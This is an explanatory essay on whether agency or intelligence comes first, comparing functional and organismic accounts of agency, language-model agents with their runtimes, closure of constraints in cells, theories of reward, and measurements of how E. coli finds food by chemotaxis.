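# Agency and Intelligence: Which Comes First in Evolution and in Artificial Systems

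## What agency, autonomy and intelligence mean, and three senses of "first"

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Intelligence is the capacity to use knowledge to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. Humans and many other animals have both. Biologists and philosophers have long asked which came first, or which depends on the other. The question now matters to engineers too, because companies build artificial systems that hold a great deal of knowledge and then try to turn them into agents.

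Two extreme cases show how far agency and intelligence can be separated. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards food using almost no information. It senses only how the concentration of an attractive chemical changes over time, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde pointed out in *Defining Agency* (2009), and has no information that it is moving through space. A large language model fresh from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict recorded text) is nearly the opposite. Its training data include much of what people have written, and it can continue a passage on organic chemistry or contract law, but it does nothing if left alone. Even ChatGPT, a finished product built on such a model, starts only when somebody sends it a prompt, as Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

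Some people expect that a system with enough knowledge will become an agent. Others answer that acting for oneself came first in evolution, that intelligence grew out of it, and that artificial systems cannot skip that step. The two sides often mean different things by the same words.

### Functional and organismic agency

Computer scientists tend to use "agent" broadly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven of the field's definitions. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a motion-sensitive light switch. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Wooldridge's agents act to meet their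 "design objectives", while Franklin and Graesser's pursue their "own agenda". Much of the dispute is about whether an agent's goals can come from its designer or must be its own.

A system has functional agency if it selects actions that reliably bring about some outcome across changing conditions, regardless of how it came to have that goal. Dung's account of minimal goal-directedness works this way. A chess program qualifies because an observer who credits it with wanting the opponent's queen will predict its moves better, while a pocket calculator does not because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring. Dung also holds that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex pretrained language model is to credit it with the goal of accurate text prediction. Although this goal is thin and the model pursues it only while someone runs it, Dung's view makes it arguable whether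 such a model "seeks nothing" in the functional sense.

Organismic agency, the stricter notion from theoretical biology, requires that a system produce and maintain itself and that its goals arise from the need to do so. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, calling language-model agents "agentic" and self-producing systems "agential". It counts only living things as currently agential.

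Barandiaran and his co-authors spelled the stricter notion out in three conditions, each necessary and, in their view, jointly sufficient.

The first is individuality. An agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer defining the boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A robot comes a little closer to being an individual because its parts are fastened together, but a designer or observer still chose the standard by which it works as a whole. A cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings by making its own components and membrane.

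Next, the system must be the source of the interaction, a condition that they call interactional asymmetry. This is harder to pin down than it looks, and they discard two obvious readings on the way. One would credit the action to whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and gliding is still something the bird does. The other would measure statistical influence, but for nearly the whole descent a diver and a person who has fallen off a cliff are physically alike. Their own proposal is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other:

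```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   where p is part of Q
```

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the whole set of conditions on their coupling. The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. The third line is asymmetrical because, during some interval T, the system's own state alters p, a part of Q. In the diver's case, muscles end the contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

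The last condition is normativity, meaning that outcomes can be better or worse for the system by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in an individual, but no norm governs them, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming serves the kitten's own norm, a body temperature at which it can live, but the mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims towards food it can metabolise meets all three conditions. It ceases to exist unless it keeps acting, and this precariousness is the source of its norm. Later theorists tie such norms to closure of constraints, an organisation whose processes produce the structures that channel them.

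On this account, being alive is sufficient for agency, at least where staying alive requires regulating one's interactions with the environment. But it is not necessary, because the processes that sustain one another could be patterns of neural activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk builds on this possibility to ask whether groups, and humans coupled to machines, can be autonomous agents. Whether a computer program could qualify is more contested.

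"Autonomy" also has two meanings. In engineering it means operating without outside control, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it. In theoretical biology it means producing and maintaining the conditions of one's own existence. A driverless taxi is autonomous only in the engineering sense, because it neither builds nor repairs itself. A bacterium in a laboratory dish is autonomous in the biological sense, even though a technician controls its entire surroundings.

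A definition of intelligence risks settling the dispute in advance. In *Free Agents*, a book on the evolution of free will, Kevin Mitchell (2023) writes that natural intelligence shows itself in behaviour that is good or bad relative to an agent's goals. If that wording were extended to machines, intelligence without agency would be impossible by definition. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes intelligence as flexible problem-solving across a wide range of problems and environments. That description alone doesn't specify whose problems they are, so it leaves open whether intelligence requires agency.

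### How a language-model agent is made

Most of the artificial agents now attracting attention are built from a language model, which gets its knowledge from pretraining. Developers then train the model further, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and the training procedure adjusts it to obtain more reward, for instance for writing code that passes tests. Finally, they place the model inside a runtime, the software that executes its tool calls, stores its memory and determines when it stops.

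*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting cycle. A user states a goal in text. The runtime assembles a prompt from that goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces reasoning and a request for an action, such as a web search. The runtime carries out the search, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again, repeating the cycle until a stopping condition is met. Chai and Railton give the example of asking such an agent to buy a cinema ticket for the evening. It may check showtimes and reviews, consider the user's past preferences and buy the ticket, without being told to do any of the intermediate steps.

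Permissions, stopping rules and the memory format sit outside the learned model, regardless of how it was trained. The paper calls this arrangement "Cartesian agency", after Descartes' division of mind from body, but uses the phrase only to describe the engineering. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore depend on whether we mean the model alone or the model together with its runtime.

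### Agency as a profile

Few of the systems in dispute have all of agency or none of it. Chai and Railton therefore treat functional agency as a profile over seven capacities, each of which can be more or less developed:

- representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it
- goal-directedness, which is having or acquiring goals and putting resources into them
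- expectation, the assigning of expected values to the available behaviours
- decision-making, or selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning and self-monitoring over sequences of actions
- learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened
- autonomy, in the engineer's sense of exercising the other six without outside control

They add a group for more sophisticated agents, including episodic memory, reasoning about other minds and self-regulation by norms. Four familiar systems compare roughly as follows on the basic seven.

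| Capacity | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Bacterium | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | One temperature | Room map, dust level | A few changing concentrations | Very broad, mostly through text |
| Goal-directedness | Set point, from the user | Clean floor, from the maker | Its own survival | A task, from the user |
| Expectation | None | Low | Very low or none | Medium |
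| Decision-making | On or off | When to start and stop | When to change direction | Which tool, which next step |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Low | None | Medium to high |
| Learning | None | Learns the map | Very little | Much in training, some during a task |
| Autonomy (engineering sense) | High, within one narrow job | High, within one narrow job | High | Varies; usually starts with a prompt |

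Only the vacuum cleaner is Chai and Railton's own example, and several of the other entries are debatable. They see little reason to deny the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, as long as its limits are kept in mind. The thermostat, whose set point is its target temperature, is harder to place than its column suggests. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by how they transform input: those that react without memory, those that follow a fixed rule that draws on memory, and those whose rule changes with the system's history. They argue that only the last class is compatible with real agency. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although engineers use both terms for a device that switches fully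 on or fully off. Neither class meets their criterion for agency, but the inconsistency shows how much such classifications depend on how a system is described.

They also object to functional definitions in general. If outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, behaviour becomes the definition, and a good imitation counts as an agent. The table lends some support to this worry. The language model outscores the bacterium on most rows, but the bacterium meets all three conditions for organismic agency, while the language model, by the reasoning that Barandiaran and colleagues apply to robots, fails the individuality condition, which the other two presuppose. So a sentence such as "the model is more of an agent than a microbe" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which sense of "agent" they mean.

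Dung's profile of agency has five dimensions. Three of them, goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, are present in a minimal form in all living things, including bacteria. Efficacy means that a system's behaviour affects the world without someone else's help. The other two dimensions are planning and acting for reasons, and Dung holds that even their simplest forms require a non-trivial degree of intelligence. If that is right, the claim that functional agency preceded intelligence can sensibly be made only about the simpler forms of agency.

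### Three senses of "first"

The claim that agency came first can have three meanings. It can mean that agency appeared earlier in time than intelligence, that intelligence cannot exist without agency, or that an engineer builds the part of a system that acts before the part that knows.

A trait can evolve before another without being necessary for it. Feathers appeared in dinosaurs before any of their descendants flew, and birds now depend on them to fly, but bats fly without feathers. Agency could likewise be the route that one lineage happened to take to intelligence. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly argues that much of the brain's organisation reflects accidents of evolution, such as limits on energy, and may have little to do with what general intelligence needs.

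If intelligence requires agency in the same system, then intelligence should not appear before agency in any lineage. The evolutionary record could therefore refute the claim that intelligence depends on agency, but it cannot establish it. Even if agency evolved first, concluding that intelligent machines also need agency requires a further premise about why intelligence depends on it.

The makers of language-model agents build the predictor first and the acting part afterwards, but this order also doesn't prove that knowledge can exist without agency. The predictor learned from text that is, according to the same paper, already a product of control: people wrote it while pursuing their own ends, and it records their solutions and corrected mistakes. A language model might therefore depend heavily on the agency of the people who wrote that text.

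### Four views of the relation

On the knowledge-first view, agency can arise from accumulated knowledge and general problem-solving ability. *why do we care about agency for alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a cautious version of this view, in which agency may be a convergent property of most AI systems once they reach a certain level of capability.

The agency-first view is that agency comes before intelligence and that intelligence depends on it. Mitchell holds this view and concludes that artificial general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency".

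On the co-development view, agency and intelligence can only grow together. Chai and Railton write that intelligence could emerge in evolution only if the agency needed to sustain it evolved alongside it.

According to the separability view, agency and intelligence can each exist, or be built, without the other. The journalist Benj Edwards took this position on language models when he called them "intelligence without agency" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

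These four positions do not all concern the same kind of agency. The LessWrong post and the Michigan paper are about functional agency. Edwards describes a language model's output as a voice that comes from no one at all, so the agency he finds missing requires there to be someone behind the voice, which functional agency does not require. Mitchell argues from living organisms, but his conclusion about machines needs only functional agency, because he would count software acting in a simulated environment as an agent.

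## How a self-maintaining organism comes to have goals

A thermostat has a target temperature of 20 degrees because a person set it. Running out of food is bad for *E. coli* in a way that a cold room is not bad for the thermostat, even though nobody gave the bacterium a goal. Theorists of biological autonomy attribute this difference to how a living cell keeps itself in existence. Proponents of the agency-first view often rely on this explanation, because if goals come from self-maintenance, a system that doesn't maintain itself can only carry out someone else's goals.

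### From a flow of energy to a standard of success

A living cell is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which differences in concentration and temperature have evened out and nothing further happens. It keeps some substances more concentrated inside than outside, and it contains many large molecules that break down over time. It has to take in energy continually to maintain these concentration differences and replace the molecules.

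Energy can build a cell's parts only if something channels it into work. When sugar burns in a dish, almost all the energy escapes as heat. In a cell, enzymes divide the same overall reaction into small steps, and the membrane lets the cell store part of the released energy as a difference in concentration between its two sides. The cell can then use the stored energy for work, such as assembling proteins. Some of the new proteins replace worn-out enzymes, and some enzymes make new membrane. The cell's enzymes and membrane therefore exist because earlier enzymes and membrane channeled energy in the same way.

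A cell falls apart if it stops doing this, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas built on this contrast in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), arguing that an organism keeps its form only by constantly replacing its matter, so its existence is always at stake for it. Barandiaran and his co-authors ground a bacterium's norm in this precariousness.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, derive purpose from the same circular process. They argue that an organism determines itself, in the sense that its activity helps to determine the conditions of its own existence. For example, the proteins that carry sugar through a bacterium's membrane are there today partly because earlier copies brought in sugar that the bacterium used to make new ones. We can therefore explain what these proteins are for by referring only to the bacterium,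 whereas to explain what a thermostat is for we have to mention the people who want a warm room.

The step from chemistry to "bad for the cell" is the most open to dispute. Someone could accept that a cell disintegrates if its energy supply stays too low and still regard "bad" as our own way of speaking. Defenders can answer that the standard belongs to the cell itself, because a cell that fails to meet it stops existing. This doesn't prove that "bad" is literally true of bacteria, but it does identify a real difference between a bacterium and a thermostat. A user can move the thermostat's target from 20 to 15 degrees without affecting whether the thermostat survives, but nobody can reassign the bacterium's need for energy in that way.

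### From self-production to closure of constraints

In 1790 Kant described organisms as both cause and effect of themselves. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this idea a modern form, which they called autopoiesis, or self-making. In their theory, a network of processes makes the components that maintain the network and its boundary. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, accept much of this but object that the central notion is vague, because organisms exchange matter and energy with their surroundings and yet are organised in a closed loop, and the theory does not specify which parts form the loop. Without that, it is hard to tell a cell from any other circular chain of events, such as the water cycle.

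In 1991, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished what a process uses up from what brings the process about. He held that a system is alive exactly when it makes everything in the second category for itself, but he left it unclear which items in a real cell belong in that category.

Stuart Kauffman, another theoretical biologist, supplied some of the missing physics. He started from the chemist Peter Atkins's idea that work is a constrained release of energy. In a steam engine, the cylinder and piston constrain the expanding steam, but the resulting work does not make them. In Kauffman's "work–constraint cycle", the work does make the constraints. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Moreno and Mossio then formalised this cycle as closure of constraints in their 2015 book on biological autonomy.

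Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint has two conditions, and both must hold at the same time scale, τ:

```
C is a constraint on the process A → B at time scale τ if and only if

(I)   B comes about differently under the influence of C
      than without it, at τ
(II)  the aspects of C that make this difference stay
      unchanged through the process, at τ
```

An enzyme meets both conditions. It makes a reaction run much faster, and it is unchanged when the reaction ends. The reaction could happen without the enzyme, but it might take centuries, which is too slow to be useful to a cell. The enzyme does change during the reaction, because it binds to the molecule it acts on, and it decays over much longer periods. So whether something is a constraint depends on the particular process and how long that process takes.

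Condition II implies that a constraint passes no energy or matter to the process it affects. The heart seems to be a counterexample, since it pushes the blood. Montévil and Mossio respond by distinguishing the chemical energy stored in the heart's muscle cells from the heart's architecture, which includes the fibres inside those cells, the heart's overall shape and its electrical conduction. The energy belongs to the process, because each beat uses some of it up. The constraint is the architecture, which turns the energy into a coordinated push and is still there after the beat.

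Constraints do wear out over longer periods, and something has to replace them. That gives the second definition:

```
C1 depends on C2 if

C1 is a constraint at time scale τ1, and
C2 is a constraint, at time scale τ2, on a process that produces
the aspects of C1 that C1 needs for its role at τ1
```

A set of constraints is closed when each member depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. A much simplified cell with three constraints illustrates this. The times are rough figures for a fast-growing bacterium.

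| Constraint | Process that it channels | Time for the process | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes, which assemble proteins | Amino acids become enzymes | Tens of seconds | Membrane |
| Enzymes that make lipids | Small molecules become membrane lipids | A fraction of a second per reaction | Ribosomes |
| Membrane | Loose parts become new ribosomes, because the membrane stops them from drifting away | A few minutes | Enzymes |

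Suppose a drug blocks the ribosomes. The membrane changes little for the first few seconds because the existing enzymes keep making lipids. As those enzymes decay, no new ones replace them, and the supply of lipids falls. The cell can then no longer repair its membrane, the parts for new ribosomes leak out, and the cell can no longer replace its ribosomes. The damage spreads around the loop with a delay at each step, so the cell can recover if the drug clears while enough of the enzymes and membrane survive.

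The cell in the table gets its sugar and amino acids from outside. This is compatible with closure, which applies to the constraints and not to the matter and energy that flow through the cell. Closure requires a process to produce a structure that channels another process, and the chain of these dependences must form a loop. It is not enough for one process to supply material to the next, as when rivers fill the sea and water from the sea forms clouds.

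*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) gives closure a compact mathematical form:

```
A(φ) = φ
```

Here φ describes the state of the system, and A is the combined effect of its processes, with the slowly changing rules of those processes held fixed. The equation describes a state that the processes reproduce, so the system's boundary, which follows from φ, also stays the same even though the processes constantly rebuild it. The paper argues that such a state exists and says there are probably others, so the same processes may sustain more than one organisation.

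### Why staying alive is not yet having goals

A system either has closure or lacks it. A cell that has almost run out of energy still produces itself, just as a well-fed cell does. Nothing in the account so far makes the first cell worse off than the second until it dies.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argued against Maturana and Varela that a system which merely produces itself could survive in stable surroundings, and might even withstand some damage, but would do nothing about a decline in its condition. Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether its condition is moving towards or away from the limit of survival, and can reverse a dangerous trend.

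A cell dies if its energy reserve falls below some minimum. For a cell that is only self-producing, all that matters is whether the reserve is above that minimum. An adaptive cell also responds to how close the reserve is to the minimum and whether it is rising or falling. Outcomes can then be better or worse by degrees. A low, falling reserve is worse than a low, rising one, and food matters more to a cell that is running out of energy. Moreno and Mossio adopted adaptivity as a requirement and count a system as autonomous only if it is both closed and adaptive.

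Bacterial swimming fits Di Paolo's description only in part. *E. coli* responds to a trend, since it changes direction more often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is falling. However, in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and is not attracted to some that it can. In such cases the bacterium tracks a chemical sign that helped its ancestors find food, regardless of its own energy reserve. Self-maintenance can explain why there is a standard of success at all, but we also need natural selection to explain why the bacterium pursues this particular chemical.

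Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that goals based on survival limits also differ in form from those in reinforcement learning, which usually represents a goal as a single number to maximise. An animal's temperature, water and energy each have lethal limits, so each drive is closer to a condition the animal has to satisfy.

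To see why the difference matters, suppose an animal must keep its average risk of death at or below 2 per cent. Foraging brings 10 units of food at a 4 per cent risk, while hiding brings no food and carries no risk. Foraging every time would exceed the limit, so the best policy is to forage half the time and hide the rest, which brings an average of 5 units of food at a 2 per cent risk.

No fixed reward for food and penalty for risk can make that mixture better than both pure choices, because its expected reward is an average of theirs. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no scalar reward can represent such a goal. The result depends on defining the limit as an average over many choices, and it doesn't show that animals randomise in this way. But it does show that a goal of staying within limits can't always be restated as maximising a number.

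### Where the explanation of reward ends

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward. Hamidi and Deacon argue that adding a reward for curiosity doesn't change this, because the engineer has only replaced one designed objective with another. They instead ask where an animal's rewards come from, and find that each answer raises a further question.

Homeostatic theories of motivation derive reward from set points, the levels at which the body tries to hold variables such as its water content. A drink is rewarding because it moves the body's water back towards its set point. The usual explanation for set points is that ancestors whose bodies maintained the wrong levels died early or left fewer offspring. But natural selection can only work on things that already survive and make varying copies of themselves, so it cannot explain how the first of them arose. Hamidi and Deacon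 conclude that the explanation must ultimately rest on the thermodynamics of systems that maintain and reproduce themselves.

Hamidi and Deacon don't think that a copying molecule such as RNA could end the regress on its own. A sequence carries information only for machinery that can read it, so a theory that starts from the sequence leaves that machinery unexplained. They start instead from the autogen, a theoretical model that Deacon developed with colleagues, in which two chemical processes keep each other in check. In the first, a set of molecules catalyze one another's production. The second assembles a by-product of those reactions into a container. Either process alone would run until it had used up its materials, but together they enclose the catalysts before that happens. If the container breaks, the catalysts spill out and produce the material for a new one. The relation between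 the two processes persists through damage and repair, and Hamidi and Deacon suggest that molecules such as RNA later took over storing it.

Evolution explains well why human bodies keep their temperature near 37 degrees, a figure that thermodynamics alone would not predict. The autogen is meant to explain a separate matter, which is how there came to be anything that a temperature could be wrong for.

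Hamidi and Deacon also hold that an artificial agent whose reward was set by an engineer has no standard of success of its own. But the outside origin of the reward cannot disqualify the agent, because animals didn't choose their set points and would be disqualified too. Their argument has to rest on the fact that an animal is currently keeping itself alive by standards that its survival depends on.

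Pacific salmon make even this difficult, because they swim upriver, spawn and die. Hamidi and Deacon can accommodate the salmon because they define an organism's ultimate goal as surviving long enough to replicate. However, that definition moves part of the standard from the individual fish to its lineage, which makes it less clear whose goal spawning is.

They admit that they have not shown how a process like the autogen could start an evolutionary process in a brain. They consider this minimal kind of agency necessary for a theory of human agency, but not sufficient. Its necessity follows almost by definition for organismic agency, but not for functional agency, since a chess program reliably pursues the opponent's queen without keeping itself in existence.

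### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame seems to maintain itself much as a cell does. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, the vapour burns, and the rising hot air pulls in fresh oxygen. If any of these processes stops, the flame goes out. A hurricane also maintains itself, by drawing up moist air from a warm sea. If maintaining itself were enough for a system to have goals, flames and hurricanes would have them.

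*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) places candles and tornadoes among systems that form a closed loop of processes but not necessarily a closed loop of constraints. A candle's wick is a constraint because it channels the flow of wax, but the flame slowly burns the wick rather than producing it.

The hollow in the top of the candle is a harder case, because the flame melts it out of the solid wax and the hollow then holds the liquid wax that feeds the flame. One could argue that the flame and the hollow maintain each other. Mossio and Bich concede that it is still controversial whether such physical systems determine themselves in some simpler sense.

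Hamidi and Deacon distinguish organisms from systems such as flames by how each affects the conditions that sustain it. A flame or a convection current uses up its energy source as fast as it can, which hastens its own end. A bacterium also gives off a great deal of heat, but it spends part of its energy on preserving and rebuilding itself.

Di Paolo's criterion, adaptivity, distinguishes a cell from a hurricane more clearly than closure does, because we can check whether a system responds when conditions get worse. A starving bacterium changes its behavior, but a flame does not conserve wax as the candle runs low, and a hurricane over cold water does not steer back to warm water.

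Closure also depends partly on how we describe the system. The process-enablement paper points out that every constraint changes over some other time scale, as any process does, so whether we find a closed loop can depend on which parts and time scales we select. Montévil and Mossio build this dependence into their definition, and biologists can usually justify the choice. An enzyme, for example, does outlast the reaction it speeds up. But in borderline cases such as the candle, two careful observers may describe the same system differently and disagree about whether it is closed.

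### Is this vitalism under another name?

Vitalists held that living things contain a special force that physics and chemistry cannot account for. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, see something similar in recent writing on organisms as agents. They argue that it is theoretically unsound to claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes the dilemma they pose. Either "agency" is a new word for something biologists already study, or it stands for a vague power that explains as little as the old vital force did. For example, saying that a hare fled "because of its agency" would not explain how it fled.

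DiFrisco adds that the word comes from talk about human intentions and beliefs. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals can't be tested unless the organisms can report their mental states. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, suspects that "agency" is often a grander name for plasticity, the capacity to respond differently in different conditions.

Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replied that by agency she means a physical result of natural processes, without conscious desire, and that its existence can be tested. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that the claims DiFrisco and Gawne attack would need strong evidence, but thinks their target is too broad.

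The charge of vitalism does not fit closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio appeal to no extra force, and in the case of the jammed ribosomes their approach lets us predict which structures should fail next and roughly when. But a critic can then turn to the other half of the dilemma, accepting the prediction as ordinary cell biology and asking what the word "agency" adds.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes two tests for a scientific concept of agency. The concept should have an identifiable place among the causes of things, and it should explain something that we could not explain without it. Closure does well on the first test. On the second, it has at least one advantage over plasticity, because it distinguishes a target on which the system's existence depends from one that a user chose. Plasticity cannot be used to make this distinction, since a thermostat also responds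 differently in different conditions. Whether biologists need the distinction in their explanations is still in dispute.

### Four conditions in place of one

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to meet the critics by dividing "agency" into parts that researchers could test separately. They agree that it explains nothing to treat agency as a basic gift of life. Anyone who attributes agency to a system, in their view, should specify how the system is organised, what conditions it needs in order to survive, and which interventions could show the attribution to be wrong. They distinguish four conditions:

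| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter and energy pass through it |
| Goal-directedness | It maintains itself in ways that favour its continued viability |
| Agency | It adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | It can rebuild what it measures, how it acts and the norms that define its future viability |

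They derive the distinctions from a formal model of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts. Removing relations from the model one at a time gives weaker organisations, which they can partly rank by what each one retains. They warn that this ranking is not an evolutionary sequence. They also give every process in the model its own delay, because a constraint acts over one period and has to be replaced within another. These delays matter for the cell with the jammed ribosomes, which survives if the drug clears before the membrane fails.

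A thermostat fails the first condition because people make and repair it. A virus on its own also fails because it depends on a host cell to make its parts, although López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a virus and its host together can take part in agent-like processes. In their account, agency does not require any particular material, so a synthetic system could qualify in principle.

They propose six measurable signatures. The first is semantic closure, in which a system's symbols help build the machinery that interprets them, as when a genome encodes the proteins that read it. Two others are sensing and acting as complementary functions, and behaviour that changes before a disturbance has fully developed. The remaining three are the ability to remake the opportunities the environment offers, an expandable stock of symbolic structures, and the ability to learn skills and correct them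 according to how they affect the system's own viability.

This answers the charge of untestability better than a general defence of agency could, because each signature can be present or absent. They still describe the profile as provisional, and they stress that a diagram of closure does not show that any actual organism has closure. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine judged that there was not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research programme, and it listed measuring how much agency a system has among the unsolved problems.

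They also describe rival views somewhat unfairly. They group Barandiaran and his co-authors with theorists who equate agency with robust goal-seeking or self-stabilisation, although Barandiaran and his co-authors also require an individual that sets its own boundary and norms. They include Moreno and Mossio among those who treat agency as a primitive, but the constraint-based account breaks self-maintenance down into enzymes, ribosomes and the ways these depend on each other.

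López-Díaz and Gershenson make anticipation the threshold for agency. A system anticipates, in their sense, if its present state and traces of its past bias what it does next in a way that suits what is likely to come, so a cell needs no separate predictor. By their definition, a system that repairs itself but anticipates nothing is autonomous but not an agent. If they are right, organismic agency involves a simple form of prediction from the start, and the claim that agency came before intelligence depends on whether prediction that simple counts as intelligence.

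## The order in which agency and intelligence appeared in evolution

*Escherichia coli* predicts about as little as any agent that biologists understand in detail. Decades of experiments on how it finds food have measured how fast it swims, how long its memory lasts and how much it can learn about its surroundings. These measurements indicate roughly how little knowledge the simplest agents need. Nervous systems, the ability to choose between actions, and planning all evolved much later.

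### How a bacterium finds food

The cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and roughly six thin, rotating filaments drive it through the water. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes how it alternates between runs and tumbles. When the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run, at about 20 micrometres per second. When they turn clockwise, they work separately and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. Runs last about a second on average but vary widely. In a 1972 track reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, one bacterium made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, and the longest lasted 3.57 seconds.

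The cell can't steer towards food. It can only change how long it swims before the next tumble, so it needs some sign of whether it is heading in a good direction. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends would be nearly hopeless. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gradient over 20 millimetres, the concentrations at the two ends of a bacterium differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, a small volume of water near either end would hold about 60 molecules of the chemical, and chance would change that number by about 8 from moment to moment.

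Macnab and Koshland suspected that bacteria compare concentrations over time, not between the two ends of the cell. They tested this on *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, by mixing the bacteria, within about a fifth of a second, into water with a different but uniform concentration of serine, an attractive amino acid. A cell that compared its two ends would have detected no difference. But after a sudden rise in serine, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for up to five minutes. After a sudden fall, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to return to normal. Macnab and Koshland concluded that the bacteria had a rudimentary "memory".

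Later work traced this memory to a few proteins:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant.
2. The binding quickly lowers the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors.
3. CheA normally activates a messenger protein, CheY, which makes the filaments turn clockwise. With less active CheY, the cell tumbles less often and its runs get longer.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. This restores CheA's activity even though the attractant is still bound.

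The fourth step is called adaptation. Because methylation lags behind binding, the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on both, so it changes only when the two concentrations differ.

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed cells to glass by a single filament, gave them small doses of attractant and recorded which way they spun. The response amounts to a subtraction:

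```
change in the tendency to run  ∝  average concentration over the last 1 s
                                  − average concentration over the 3 s before that
```

In a constant concentration, however high, the two averages cancel. If the concentration rises steadily by one unit per second, the average for the last second exceeds the earlier average by about two units, and the cell keeps running. Mutants without the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups respond to the concentration during the last second much as normal cells do, but they cannot compare it with the earlier average.

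Four seconds is a sensible length for this memory. As Berg explains, a cell that averaged over much less than a second would be misled by chance fluctuations. If it averaged for much longer, it would tumble several times before reaching a result, which would then apply to a direction it was no longer moving in. Longer runs wouldn't help, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

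Some simple numbers show how longer runs in good directions add up to progress. Suppose that the bacterium moves along a line, that its runs last 1.2 seconds when they go up the gradient and 0.8 seconds when they go down, and that it makes equally many of each:

```
gained in a run up:             20 µm/s × 1.2 s = 24 µm
lost in a run down:             20 µm/s × 0.8 s = 16 µm
time for two runs and tumbles:  1.2 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 s
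net drift:                      (24 − 16) / 2.2 ≈ 3.6 µm/s
```

The run lengths here are illustrative, and real bacteria respond less symmetrically. According to Berg, cells ignore the gradual falls in concentration that they meet in nature, so runs down a gradient keep their usual length. He called *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason. Macnab and Koshland thought that cells tumble more often when they swim down a gradient, but they had tested sudden, large falls. With downward runs of one second instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives a drift of 1.7 µm per second. Berg's simulation of 100 cells in three dimensions gave the same figure, though the close match is partly luck. Drift can be faster in steep gradients. The BioNumbers entry *Drift velocity in steep gradient of attractant* gives about 7 µm per second.

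### How little the bacterium knows

A cell would need one bit of information per run, or about one bit per second, to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much it gets. They tracked swimming cells to measure the changes in concentration a cell meets as it moves. They also held other cells still, changed the attractant around them in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of CheA. They found that a typical cell gets about a hundredth of a bit per second in a gradient where the concentration changes substantially only over several millimetres to a centimetre.

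A tip about whether to go up or down that is right 56 per cent of the time carries about a hundredth of a bit of information. That would be a poor basis for any single decision, but a bacterium makes tens of thousands of runs a day and only needs to do slightly better than chance on average.

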